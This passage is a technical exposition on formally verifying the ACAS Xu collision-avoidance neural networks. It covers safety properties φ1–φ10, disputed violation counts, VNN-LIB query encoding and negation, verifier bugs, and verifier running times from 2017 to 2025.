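This is a weak requirement, because a network can advise a turn throughout the region and still satisfy φ2, as long as at least one other turn scores worse than COC. But every counterexample to φ2 is an input where the network advises a turn, since some turn must rank first if COC ranks last. A very poor score for COC can also change which advisory the system chooses when it averages scores over the intruder's possible positions.

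**φ7: neither strong turn may be best.** The property applies to network N_1,9, which handles a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 100 seconds. That long before the aircraft lose vertical separation, a strong turn would be an overreaction. COC or either weak turn may be best, which allows 72 of the 120 possible orders of the scores. The precondition covers the network's entire input range, so one bad input anywhere in that range violates the property.

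**φ8: COC or weak left must be best.** The ownship has been turning weakly left, and τ is again 100 seconds. The intruder is behind it on the right and flies in nearly the same direction. The network may advise continuing the turn or ending it. φ8 rules out a stronger left turn, which would be excessive, and any right turn, which would reverse the manoeuvre towards the intruder's side.

### Verdicts in 2017 and since

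In the table below, the hours are the total for the checks that Reluplex finished.

| | Verdict in 2017 | Hours | Verdict with later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | holds on 41 networks, timeout on 4 | 110 | holds on all 45 |
| φ2 | violated on 35, holds on 1 | 23 | violated on at least 34 of 36 |
| φ3 | holds on 42 | 7.8 | holds on 42 |
| φ4 | holds on 42 | 3.5 | holds on 42 |
| φ5 | holds | 5.4 | holds |
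| φ6 | holds | 50 | holds |
| φ7 | timeout | – | violated |
| φ8 | violated | 11 | violated |
| φ9 | holds | 28 | holds |
| φ10 | holds | 5.5 | holds |

The later verdicts come mainly from a run MathWorks published with the R2026a release of its software. It proved φ1 on all 45 networks, including the four that Reluplex could not finish. It also proved φ3, φ5, φ6, φ9 and φ10 again with a different method, which is useful because possible rounding errors leave a small doubt about each Reluplex proof.

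For φ4, MathWorks lists the intruder's speed as 0 to 400 feet per second, but the original property specifies 700 to 800, so the MathWorks result may apply to a different input region. The 2017 proof covers the original bounds.

φ7 is the one property whose status changed from unknown to violated. MathWorks had to raise the limit on its search to get an answer. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, list results from several verifiers, and two of them also found φ7 violated: Marabou, which is Reluplex's successor, and the exact method of a tool called NNV. Reluplex again timed out, this time after 12 hours. Three separate verifiers thus agree that N_1,9 advises a strong turn somewhere in its range. MathWorks stores the offending input without describing it, so its example does not show whether the fault lies in a plausible encounter or in some remote corner of the range.

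### Whether 34 or 35 networks violate φ2

Katz and colleagues counted 35 networks that violate φ2. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) counted 34 in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, and modified each one to satisfy the property.

The difference does not come from the choice of networks. Applying φ2 to all 45 networks, as in VNN-COMP, raises the count, with MathWorks finding violations on 39. Five of these are among the nine networks whose previous advisory was COC, which the original property excludes. The other 34 are among the original 36 networks. The search ended without an answer on the remaining two of those 36, N_3,3 and N_4,2.

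Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, so the 34 violations have strong support. That leaves N_3,3 and N_4,2 in question. If both the 2017 proof and the MathWorks counterexamples are correct, Reluplex must have proved φ2 on one of these two networks and reported a counterexample on the other. The two counts differ on the network with the reported counterexample.

The comparison by Liang and colleagues shows the same uncertainty. For the original 36 networks they give these results:

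| Verifier | Violated | Holds | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 34 | 1 | 1 |
| Marabou | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| NNV (exact method) | 29 | 1 | 6 |

The count of 35 comes from Reluplex in 2017 and from its successor, Marabou. In the newer results, Reluplex reached only 34. A rounding error is the most likely explanation. If COC and another advisory are almost tied for the worst score, a tiny numerical error can reverse their order and make a safe input look like a counterexample.

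The better count is therefore 34, since a 35th violation should count only if someone can reproduce it. The MathWorks timeouts do not prove that N_3,3 and N_4,2 are both safe, especially since the company warns that its counterexample search is partly random and can give different totals on another run.

### Was the rule wrong, or the network?

φ2 fails on 34 of 36 networks, which might mean that it is a bad property. Katz and colleagues report that the violations were later judged acceptable, without saying who judged them. Their explanation is that the networks strongly favour the advisory they gave last. If that advisory was a turn, a network may continue to advise a turn even when the intruder is far away.

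Such a preference is reasonable in itself, because an aircraft that changed course every second would be hard to fly and hard for others to predict. φ2 applies only to networks whose previous advisory was a turn, where this preference works against COC. On this view, the engineers did not account for a deliberate feature of the system when they wrote φ2, and the networks' behavior revealed the oversight.

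However, a preference for the previous advisory only partly explains a violation of φ2. It explains why one turn outranks COC, but a violation requires all four turns to outrank it. If the previous advisory was weak left, the preference would put weak left first, and perhaps strong left close behind. It gives no obvious reason why both right turns, which would reverse the manoeuvre, should also score better than flying straight on.

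The newer results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation from Katz and colleagues. MathWorks found φ2 violated on N_1,2 to N_1,6, where the previous advisory was COC. A preference for the previous advisory should improve COC's score in these networks, yet each of them scores COC worst at some input in the region. Katz and colleagues had not tested φ2 on these networks when they gave their explanation.

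N_4,5 is also hard to reconcile with that explanation. Its previous advisory was strong left, yet it satisfies φ10, which requires COC to score best when a fast intruder is at least 36,000 feet away, off to the left or behind, and flying the opposite way. The same network violates φ2, so it scores COC worst at some input where a slow intruder is more than 55,000 feet away. The bias toward strong left is evidently too weak to decide every distant encounter, and something else must contribute to the violations.

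φ2 may be too broad. It doesn't limit the intruder's direction, so it covers an intruder dead ahead, which the ownship would reach in 44 to 56 seconds at the speeds in the precondition. If the table already favours a turn at that point, all four turns might reasonably score better than flying straight on, since each takes the ownship off the collision course. COC should then rank last, and φ2 would be wrong for those inputs. If the violations also occur with the intruder behind the ownship, this argument fails, because the ownship is faster and is moving away from the intruder.

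The location of the counterexamples therefore matters more than their number. For N_2,1, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues plot the worst-scored advisory at each intruder position around the ownship and mark a region where it is COC. The plot shows only one slice of one network, because it fixes the intruder's heading and both speeds, with the intruder moving at only 7.5 feet per second. Deciding whether the rule or the networks are wrong would require the same information for the whole region φ2 covers, and a comparison with the lookup table. If the table also scores COC worst at these inputs, the networks match the table and the rule misdescribes the system. Otherwise, the networks are inaccurate. Katz and colleagues do not report such a comparison for φ2.

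Both the rule and the networks look doubtful on the published evidence. The rule ignores the system's preference for continuing a turn and may cover too wide a range of directions. The networks rank COC last in cases that this preference does not explain. "Acceptable" may still fairly describe the consequences, because few real encounters combine such extreme speeds, but the reason Katz and colleagues give is insufficient.

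Researchers who repair networks have not adopted the lenient judgement. Boetius and colleagues chose φ2 after noting that more networks violate it than any of the other nine properties, and they treated all 34 cases as faults to remove. φ2 is a convenient test for repair methods because many networks fail it. Repairing those networks does not make them safer if their original behaviour was acceptable, and a result on φ2 is better read as a measure of the repair method than as progress on collision avoidance.

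φ8 had a much clearer outcome. Reluplex found an input where N_2,9 advises neither COC nor weak left, and there the network disagreed with the lookup table. The same discrepancy had already appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues accepted it as a fault in the network and said that retraining would address it. The published benchmark evidently kept the old version, since MathWorks still finds φ8 violated.

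The table was decisive here because it gave the engineers an answer that depended on neither the rule nor the network. φ8 is also better written than φ2 because it permits the previous advisory as one of two answers, so a network that tends to continue its turn can satisfy it. Revising φ2 in the same way could test the proposed explanation for its results. The revised rule would require either COC or each network's previous advisory to be best when the intruder is distant and slow. If the tendency to repeat the previous advisory were the whole explanation, the 34 networks would satisfy this rule, even though it allows fewer turns to be best than φ2 does.

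## Writing the property as a query for a verifier

Because a verifier searches for a violation, its user has to describe the violation rather than the property. This description is the query. For a network f and a property with precondition P and postcondition Q, the query is

there is an x such that P(x) ∧ ¬Q(f(x))

where ¬ means "not". Three rules are enough to work out ¬Q for any ordering property:

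- ¬(A ∨ B) becomes ¬A ∧ ¬B
- ¬(A ∧ B) becomes ¬A ∨ ¬B
- ¬(y_i < y_j) becomes y_j ≤ y_i

"And" and "or" change places. Each comparison swaps its two sides and now includes ties.

### Four properties turned into queries

The postcondition of φ3 joins four comparisons with "or", one for each turn that may outrank COC. Its negation is

y0 ≤ y1 ∧ y0 ≤ y2 ∧ y0 ≤ y3 ∧ y0 ≤ y4

This is a single group of four comparisons. It describes an output where COC is best or tied for best.

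φ7 forbids both strong turns. Its postcondition has three alternatives joined by "or", one for each permitted advisory, so the negation has three brackets joined by "and":

(y3 ≤ y0 ∨ y4 ≤ y0) ∧ (y3 ≤ y1 ∨ y4 ≤ y1) ∧ (y3 ≤ y2 ∨ y4 ≤ y2)

Verifiers often work with disjunctive normal form instead, which is an "or" of groups. Each group then describes a convex set of outputs, and the verifier can search for each one separately. To get there, one picks a comparison from every bracket in all possible ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. Six of them mix y3 and y4, and they are redundant: whichever strong turn has the lower score satisfies all three brackets alone. Two groups remain:

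(y3 ≤ y0 ∧ y3 ≤ y1 ∧ y3 ≤ y2) ∨ (y4 ≤ y0 ∧ y4 ≤ y1 ∧ y4 ≤ y2)

In one group, strong left outranks or ties with every permitted advisory, and in the other, strong right does. The query does not compare y3 with y4, because the output is unsafe whichever is lower.

φ8 permits only COC and weak left. Negating it gives two brackets with three comparisons each, so multiplying out produces nine groups. The same argument reduces them to three, one for each forbidden advisory:

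(y2 ≤ y0 ∧ y2 ≤ y1) ∨ (y3 ≤ y0 ∧ y3 ≤ y1) ∨ (y4 ≤ y0 ∧ y4 ≤ y1)

For local robustness, suppose the network advises strong right at the chosen point. The postcondition is that y4 is lower than each of the other four scores, and the negation is

y0 ≤ y4 ∨ y1 ≤ y4 ∨ y2 ≤ y4 ∨ y3 ≤ y4

| Property | Permitted winners | "Or" in the postcondition | Groups in the query | Comparisons per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
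| φ3 | the four turns | yes | 1 | 4 |
| φ7 | COC, weak left, weak right | yes | 2 | 3 |
| φ8 | COC, weak left | yes | 3 | 2 |
| Local robustness | strong right | no | 4 | 1 |

There is one group for each forbidden advisory and, within it, one comparison for each permitted advisory.

An "or" in a query file therefore doesn't indicate that the property is disjunctive. The robustness query contains an "or" even though its postcondition uses only "and", while the query for φ3, the standard example of a disjunctive property, contains none. Classifying benchmarks by searching their files for "or" would misclassify both.

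### The file format

Most verifiers read queries in VNN-LIB, a format that the verification competition VNN-COMP also uses. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version. It combines the existing formats ONNX, which stores the trained network, and SMT-LIB, a language for logical formulas. SMT-LIB puts the operator before the things it applies to, so (<= a b) means a ≤ b.

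In the notation of the current version, 2.0, the output part of φ3 looks like this:

```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [1,5])
  (declare-output Y real [1,5]))

(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,2]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,3]))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,4]))
```

The outputs form a single row, numbered 0, with five columns, so Y[0,3] is the score of strong left. All assertions must be true together, which makes four separate lines equivalent to one "and". A complete file also has a line with the version number and two assertions for each input, its lower and upper limit. For φ7, the declaration stays the same and the output part is:

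```
(assert (or
  (and (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,2]))
  (and (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,2]))))
```

A reader can't tell from these lines alone that they describe the unsafe outputs, and the literature has been inconsistent about whether to specify the safe or the unsafe ones. Demarchi and colleagues describe the postcondition as the safe zone. In their example, a cruise control network's suggested acceleration must stay between −3 and 1, and they write exactly that constraint. A verifier that treats it as a query will search for an input with an *acceptable* acceleration and almost certainly find one, returning a SAT verdict that would look like a failure.

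VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, has the same problem. It explains a line such as y1 <= y2 in a property file as the requirement that one advisory's score must not exceed another's, but in the file for φ3 such a line is part of the violation. The tutorial also says that COC is never selected if its lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other advisory, "which is what Property 3 requires". That condition would make COC the worst advisory throughout the region, whereas φ3 only requires one turn to beat COC. The tutorial's code passes the file directly to NNV, so these errors may not affect its results, but a reader who writes a new property file from the explanation will encode the property backwards.

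Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard defines what a query file means. Daggitt (2025) announced it in December 2025, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, along with software libraries that read the format and check files for errors. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old version needed replacing because it had no formal grammar and verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language. It also lacked a formal semantics, an exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a verifier or query generator handled files correctly.

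Under the new semantics, a query is satisfiable if some input makes every assertion true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. So the cruise control example, read as a query, is a search for acceptable behaviour. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole definition in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts are consistent with one another.

The VNN-LIB grammar has "and", "or" and six comparisons (<, <=, >, >=, == and !=), but no "not", so users must negate the property themselves before writing the file. Daggitt (2024) argues that users should instead state the property in a high-level language and have a compiler negate it and produce the VNN-LIB query. This seems better for ordering properties, because it is easy to mix up "and" and "or" when negating them by hand.

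A file can now also declare the same network twice and compare the two runs, so users can require that any two nearby inputs get the same label. In the old version, they first had to merge two copies of the network into one model. A file must now state its number type as well. The word "real" in the fragments above lets the verifier treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds its results. A verdict on such a query may therefore be wrong for the deployed network. Roy and colleagues allow this because many existing verifiers work this way, but they want whoever writes the query to agree to it explicitly.

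### One number instead of a formula

The query can also be written without "and" or "or". The comparison y_i < y_j is true exactly when the margin y_j − y_i is positive. "And" becomes a minimum, because several margins are all positive exactly when the smallest is, and "or" becomes a maximum, because at least one is positive exactly when the largest is. Any ordering property then reduces to the condition that a single number g is positive for every input that satisfies the precondition.

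For φ3 this number is

g = max(y0 − y1, y0 − y2, y0 − y3, y0 − y4) = y0 − min(y1, y2, y3, y4)

The same steps give the others:

| Property | g |
|---|---|
| φ3 | y0 − min(y1, y2, y3, y4) |
| φ7 | min(y3, y4) − min(y0, y1, y2) |
| φ8 | min(y2, y3, y4) − min(y0, y1) |
| Local robustness (strong right) | min(y0, y1, y2, y3) − y4 |

In each row, g is the lowest score among the forbidden advisories minus the lowest score among the permitted ones. For the earlier example scores (COC 900, weak left 100, weak right 700, strong left 860, strong right 500), g is 800 for φ3 and 400 for both φ7 and φ8. These values are positive, so the output satisfies all three properties. It fails robustness with the label strong right, where g is −400 because weak left has the lowest score.

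*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel et al., 2017) builds this calculation into the network by adding a linear layer that computes the margins. For φ3 the layer has four rows, and the row (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) turns the five scores into y0 − y1. A max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest of its inputs, then implements the "or". An "and" needs the minimum instead, which is computed by negating the inputs, taking their maximum, and negating the result. The extended network has one output. If its lowest value over the precondition is positive, the property holds. If that value is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

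A later version of this work, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), notes that such layers can represent any combination of "and" and "or" over linear inequalities. It also shows how to convert max-pooling into linear layers and ReLUs. For two numbers the conversion is short:

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

A verifier for plain ReLU networks can therefore handle φ3, φ7 and φ8 without any special treatment of logic.

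Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this form in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, where they define every output requirement as f(N(x)) > 0 for some function f of the network's outputs. The verifiers they study compute a lower bound on the minimum of f, using an approximation that includes every output the network can produce and usually some that it cannot. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound may come entirely from the impossible outputs, so it is not a counterexample and the verifier has to divide the problem into smaller parts and try again.

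### Encoding errors

A verifier can correctly answer a query that misstates the intended property. The result then looks like a proof or refutation of that property, but it applies to a different one.

Reversing the score convention can make a query test the wrong property. MathWorks multiplies the outputs of its ACAS Xu networks by −1, which makes the highest score the best. It therefore states φ3 as a rule that COC must not have the maximum score, and it must change a setting of the verifier α,β-CROWN from "max" to "min" to match. If someone ran the φ3 fragment above on one of these networks without converting it, COC having the lowest score would mean that COC is the worst advisory, so the query would test the postcondition of φ2 on the input region of φ3. A network that advised COC in every head-on encounter would pass, and one that sensibly ranked COC last would fail.

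Output numbering causes similar trouble because VNN-LIB 2.0 numbers outputs from 0, while the NNV tutorial runs in MATLAB, which indexes from 1. COC is therefore output 0 in the file and output 1 in the code. Copying an index unchanged from one to the other makes the rule apply to a neighbouring advisory.

The author also has to decide whether a tie counts as a violation, though this matters less. The postcondition of φ3 uses strict comparisons, so its query uses ≤, and a tie between COC and the best turn counts as a violation. This is correct if the controller picks the first advisory with the lowest score, because COC comes first in the list. With the same controller, φ8's query is slightly too strict. If weak left and weak right tie, the controller picks weak left, which φ8 permits, but the query still counts the tie as a violation. Using < instead of ≤ in the query would permit ties.

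In practice, rounding tends to blur this distinction. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five leading verifiers on 225 robustness queries built so that the right verdict was always UNSAT. Three of the verifiers wrongly returned SAT, eight times in total. They attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance, the small amount by which a solver lets a constraint be violated. For example, several verifiers failed when the radius of the box was 99.9% of the largest radius at which the network was still robust. If a verdict depends on whether a comparison is strict, it is probably too close for such a tool to decide.

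φ1 limits COC's score to 1500. Networks often work with rescaled scores, z = (y − a)/b, so the limit must become (1500 − a)/b. If it is left at 1500 and the network's rescaled scores never get that high, the verifier will return an UNSAT verdict that proves nothing about φ1. Rescaling doesn't affect the output conditions of the other nine properties, because rescaling all five scores alike keeps their order, but the input limits must be converted in all ten. According to the documentation for CAISAR, a verification platform, its ACAS Xu values differ from those in the specification because they come from the repository of the verifier Marabou. A reader who compares the two without knowing about the rescaling could easily mistake the file for a different property.

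The query's size becomes a problem when authors combine properties. If two properties must both hold, a violation of either one counts, so the numbers of groups add. Combining φ3's rule with φ7's takes 1 + 2 = 3 groups. If only one of several conditions needs to hold, a violation must break all of them, so the numbers multiply. φ7 and φ8 are small examples of this, with eight and nine groups before simplification.

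Expanding the negation of a property can produce a very large number of groups. The CIFAR-100 rules of Leino and colleagues form an "or" of 20 alternatives, one for each superclass, with 475 comparisons each. Multiplying out the negation mechanically gives 475^20 groups, a 54-digit number. Sorting the violations by the winning class gives far fewer groups. There are 100 possible winners, each with four other members in its superclass, and any of 95 outside classes might outrank one of those members, which makes 100 × 4 × 95 = 38,000 groups. The form with minimum and maximum avoids the expansion entirely, because its size grows only in proportion to that of the original formula.

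### When a verifier combines its verdicts wrongly

A verifier that mishandles the "or" can return a false verdict even on a correct query. Troxell and colleagues found such a fault in a popular open-source verifier. They computed the exact distance at which a small network's label changes, then set the radius of the box slightly larger so that a counterexample had to exist. The verifier returned UNSAT for some of these queries.

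The fault was in a preliminary step that uses mixed-integer programming, a method that represents the state of each ReLU by a variable equal to 0 or 1. This step went through the groups of the query one at a time and appeared to return the verdict for the last group as the verdict for the whole query. The false result required four conditions:

- The query had more than one group.
- At least one group before the last was feasible, meaning that some input satisfied it.
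- The last group was infeasible.
- The preliminary step was switched on.

If a network sometimes advises strong left but never strong right, the query for φ7 has a feasible strong left group first and an infeasible strong right group last. The faulty step would return UNSAT, which would amount to a false certificate that the network never advises a strong turn. φ3 could not trigger the fault because its query has only one group. Troxell and colleagues discovered the fault with a robustness query.

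The correct rule for combining the verdicts is:

| Verdicts on the groups | Verdict on the query | Property |
|---|---|---|
| at least one SAT | SAT | violated |
| all UNSAT | UNSAT | holds |
| no SAT, at least one unresolved | unknown | undecided |

The developers have since corrected the verifier to follow this rule. It can stop at the first SAT, but it must check every group before it returns UNSAT.

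An error of this kind can go unnoticed for a long time because ordinary benchmarks do not include known answers. According to Troxell and colleagues, VNN-COMP treats a network as robust if no verifier produces a valid counterexample, which relies on the verifiers being sound. Their paper withholds the faulty verifier's name for anonymous review, so the verifier's users cannot tell from the paper which of their old queries with UNSAT verdicts to run again. They can avoid the fault by submitting each group as a separate query and applying the table by hand, since a query with one group cannot trigger it.

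## Proving that one of several orderings always holds

A verifier can prove a fixed-label property by comparing the required output with each of the others independently. If strong right must be best, the verifier proves y4 < y0 over the whole region, then y4 < y1, and so on. Each proof bounds one margin, and the four together prove the property.

The rule "COC is not best" cannot be divided this way. At every input in the region, at least one turn must outrank COC, but that turn may be weak left in one part of the region and weak right in another. Showing that a single turn outranks COC throughout the region would prove the rule, but a network can satisfy the rule without having such a turn.

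### An example with one input

Take a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, and three outputs:

- COC: y0 = 0
- left: y1 = x − 0.2
- right: y2 = −x − 0.2

The property requires that y0 not be the lowest score. Since y0 is zero, y1 and y2 are the margins, and a turn outranks COC wherever its score is negative. The left turn's score is negative when x < 0.2, and the right turn's is negative when x > −0.2. Together these ranges cover the whole interval, so the property holds.

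A verifier that bounds each margin separately finds that y1 and y2 each range from −1.2 to 0.8. Neither is always negative, so neither comparison can be proved on its own. These bounds allow both to be 0.8 at once, which would make COC best. In fact, y1 reaches 0.8 only at x = 1, where y2 is −1.2, but separate bounds don't capture this relationship.

Splitting the interval at x = 0 solves the problem. On the left half y1 is at most −0.2, and on the right half y2 is at most −0.2, so each half has its own witness. Any split point between −0.2 and 0.2 works.

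Averaging the two margins also works, without any split:

(y1 + y2)/2 = −0.2 for every x

If the average of two numbers is negative, at least one of them is negative. This proves the property in one step, without working out which turn wins at each x. The weights need not be equal. With weight w on y1 and 1 − w on y2, the average is (2w − 1)x − 0.2, which stays negative on the whole interval when w is between 0.4 and 0.6. The proof fails if all the weight is on one turn, which amounts to choosing a single witness.

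### The weighted-average rule

The same idea works for any number of inputs and turns, as long as the outputs are linear (each a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) and the region is convex, closed and bounded. Write m_j = y_j − y0 for the margin of turn j, which is negative where that turn outranks COC. Then "COC is not best" holds throughout the region exactly when there are weights w1 to w4, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

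w1·m1(x) + w2·m2(x) + w3·m3(x) + w4·m4(x) < 0 for every x in the region

Such weights prove the property because if COC were best or tied for best at some x, all four margins would be zero or more, and so would their weighted average. This half of the rule holds for any network, linear or not.

Conversely, such weights exist whenever the property holds. The four margins at each x are the coordinates of a point. Over the whole region, these points form a convex set, because linear functions map convex sets to convex sets. The unsafe set, where every coordinate is zero or more, is also convex. If the property holds, the two sets do not meet, so a flat surface separates them, and its coefficients are the weights. None can be negative, because the unsafe set extends without limit in the positive direction of every coordinate and would eventually cross a surface with a negative coefficient.

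In the example, the margins trace a line segment from (−1.2, 0.8) to (0.8, −1.2), which passes just below and to the left of the forbidden quarter. The line m1 + m2 = 0, which corresponds to equal weights, separates the segment from the quarter.

A property whose query has several groups needs a set of weights for each group. For φ7, one set must rule out strong left as the winner and another must rule out strong right. A fixed-label property has only one comparison in each group, so the only possible weight is 1. Bounding each margin alone is therefore enough for a fixed label when the network is linear.

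### Why real networks still need splitting

ReLUs bend the outputs, and the weights may then not exist. Change the example to

- y0 = 0
- y1 = ReLU(x) − 0.1
- y2 = ReLU(−x) − 0.1

The property still holds, because left scores −0.1 when x ≤ 0 and right scores −0.1 when x ≥ 0. At x = 1 the margins are 0.9 and −0.1, so their weighted average is negative only if w is below 0.1. At x = −1 the margins are −0.1 and 0.9, so the average is negative only if w is above 0.9. No weight satisfies both conditions. The margins now trace an L instead of a straight segment, and the average of its two ends lies in the unsafe set. Splitting at x = 0, where the ReLUs bend, gives two linear halves, each with an obvious witness.

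In principle, a verifier could do this for a whole network. Once it fixes whether each ReLU passes or blocks its input, the network is linear on a convex piece of the region, and the weighted-average rule settles that piece. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. Many are impossible, but no known method always avoids checking exponentially many. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even when the query is a single "and" group, as it is for φ3. They did this by encoding logic puzzles as networks. For example, if q1, q2 and q3 are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, so a ReLU can compute an "or".

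Cutting the region into small boxes also works in principle. Suppose that at every input in a closed, bounded region some turn strictly outranks COC. The scores are continuous, so if the boxes are small enough, each has one turn that outranks COC throughout it. Small boxes don't guarantee a proof of local robustness, because every box on the border between two turns fails that test. To prove "COC is not best" in such a box, it is enough to show that either one of the turns outranks COC throughout it.

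The less the turns' winning areas overlap, the smaller the boxes must be. In the linear example the overlap is 0.4 wide, so any piece shorter than 0.4 has a single witness. With five inputs, the border between two witnesses is usually a four-dimensional surface, so halving the side of the boxes multiplies the number along the border by about 16. A true property with a narrow overlap can therefore take a lot of computation to prove by this method alone.

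### How verifiers treat the unsafe set

Reluplex adds all the comparisons in a group to the network's equations and the input limits, then searches for one input that satisfies them all. It builds on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex represents each ReLU with two variables, its value before and after the function, and lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function while it adjusts other variables. After five adjustments to the same ReLU, it splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU passes its input through and one where it outputs zero. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs determined which case applied to all the others, because each split tightens the limits on the remaining variables.

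This lazy splitting made Reluplex much faster than general-purpose solvers. Katz and colleagues compared them on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and the optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any of them.

When a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of the inequalities is a contradiction. The simplex method finds such a sum, so a solver of this kind does not have to search for a witness separately. In the linear example, the query requires 0 ≤ y1 and 0 ≤ y2. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −0.4, which is the same proof as the one that uses the average. Marabou keeps this basic design.

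The "or" in a postcondition therefore does not slow Reluplex down. In 2017 it needed about 11 minutes per network for φ3 and five minutes for φ4, compared with 5 to 50 hours for each of the four fixed-label properties. φ3 is probably easy because it is satisfied if any of four turns beats COC, in a situation where COC is plainly wrong, which leaves large margins. A fixed label also requires up to four searches, one for each competing output, but that explains at most a factor of four. The size of the input box does not explain the difference, since φ5 covers a smaller share of the input space than φ3.

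Other verifiers compute the set of outputs the network can produce from the region and check whether it overlaps the unsafe set. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) briefly describes the current tools. Two of them, nnenum and NNV, use star sets, which describe a many-sided shape as a linear function of a few constrained variables. In an exact calculation, the tool splits the set in two whenever a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative. Each final piece is linear, so a linear program can decide whether it overlaps the unsafe set. This test gives the same answer as the weighted-average rule.

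Computing the exact set of outputs is slow, so these tools start with a simpler set that encloses all the outputs. The shape of the enclosure matters for a disjunctive property. In the linear example, separate bounds on y1 and y2 give a square that overlaps the forbidden quarter. A zonotope, a symmetric shape that records how the outputs vary together, gives the exact segment, which doesn't overlap the quarter. If an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the tool has to refine the enclosure. CORA, which uses zonotopes, also works backwards from the unsafe set, repeatedly narrowing down the inputs that could lead to it.

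α,β-CROWN and PyRAT bound the outputs and divide the region wherever the bounds are too loose to decide the query. Within an "and" group, refuting one comparison throughout a subregion is enough to clear that subregion, and the next subregion may use a different comparison. If the query has several groups, the tool must clear each one in this way.

A tool can branch on inputs, by splitting the range of x, or on neurons, by fixing whether a ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero. The choice matters for a disjunctive property like the one in the linear example. A tool that branches only on neurons and bounds each margin separately can never prove that property, because the example has no ReLUs to branch on.

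Writing the query as a single number, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* does, removes this obstacle. In the example the number is

g = y0 − min(y1, y2) = −y1 + ReLU(y1 − y2)

and the property holds if g is always positive. The formula adds a ReLU that bends where y1 = y2, at x = 0. Branching on it separates the inputs where left scores better from those where right does, which is the split that worked before.

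The tool may not even need to branch. For any slope a between 0 and 1, ReLU(z) ≥ a·z, and therefore

g ≥ −(1 − a)·y1 − a·y2

The right-hand side is a weighted average with its sign reversed, and a = 0.5 gives g ≥ 0.2. Choosing a slope for this ReLU is the same as choosing the weights. α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tightens bounds by gradient ascent, adjusts such slopes, so it can find the average by itself if the query has this form.

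### Running times in 2017 and 2025

VNN-COMP 2025 checked φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six properties on one network, which makes 186 queries. A tool had 116 seconds for each. Kaulen and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | "Holds" | "Violated" | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 185 |
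| CORA | 137 | 46 | 183 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 161 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 110 |

SobolBox samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that the property holds (UNSAT) if it finds no unsafe output. Its 118 "holds" verdicts are therefore not proofs, and its developer calls such verdicts high-confidence but unsound. On one φ2 query, it reported that the property holds, although five of the other six tools found a counterexample.

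The totals also show how many networks violate φ2. Of the 47 violations, three are of φ3 and three of φ4, all on networks that the original definitions exclude, and one each is of φ7 and φ8. The remaining 39 are of φ2, which matches the 39 networks on which MathWorks had already found counterexamples. If the competition verdicts are right, the two networks MathWorks could not decide, N_3,3 and N_4,2, must therefore satisfy φ2, and 34 of the original 36 networks violate it.

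The next table compares the times, in seconds, for Reluplex in 2017 and nnenum in 2025. The nnenum times appear to include about 0.9 seconds to start the program.

| Property | Reluplex | nnenum |
|---|---|---|
| φ2, violated networks | 2,355 on average | mostly 1 to 2 |
| φ3 | 670 on average | at most 1.5 |
| φ4 | 297 on average | at most 1.4 |
| φ5 | 19,355 | 1.9 |
| φ6 | 180,288 | 4.7 |
| φ7 | timeout | 32.7 |
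| φ8 | 40,102 | 1.2 |
| φ9 | 99,634 | 2.9 |
| φ10 | 19,944 | 1.5 |

The time for φ6 fell from 50 hours to under five seconds, a factor of about 38,000. The hardware differs, but dividing the work perfectly among nnenum's 64 virtual processors would explain only a factor of 64, so most of the gain probably comes from better algorithms. α,β-CROWN, which uses a graphics card, typically took 6 to 9 seconds per query, including about six seconds of start-up time.

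The benchmark barely separates the best tools any more, though some of them are still slow on parts of it. NeuralSAT took more than 90 seconds to find some of the counterexamples, and one took 114 seconds, just inside the time limit. PyRAT took 110 seconds to prove φ2 on N_3,3, while nnenum took about five.

### Five inputs and thousands of inputs

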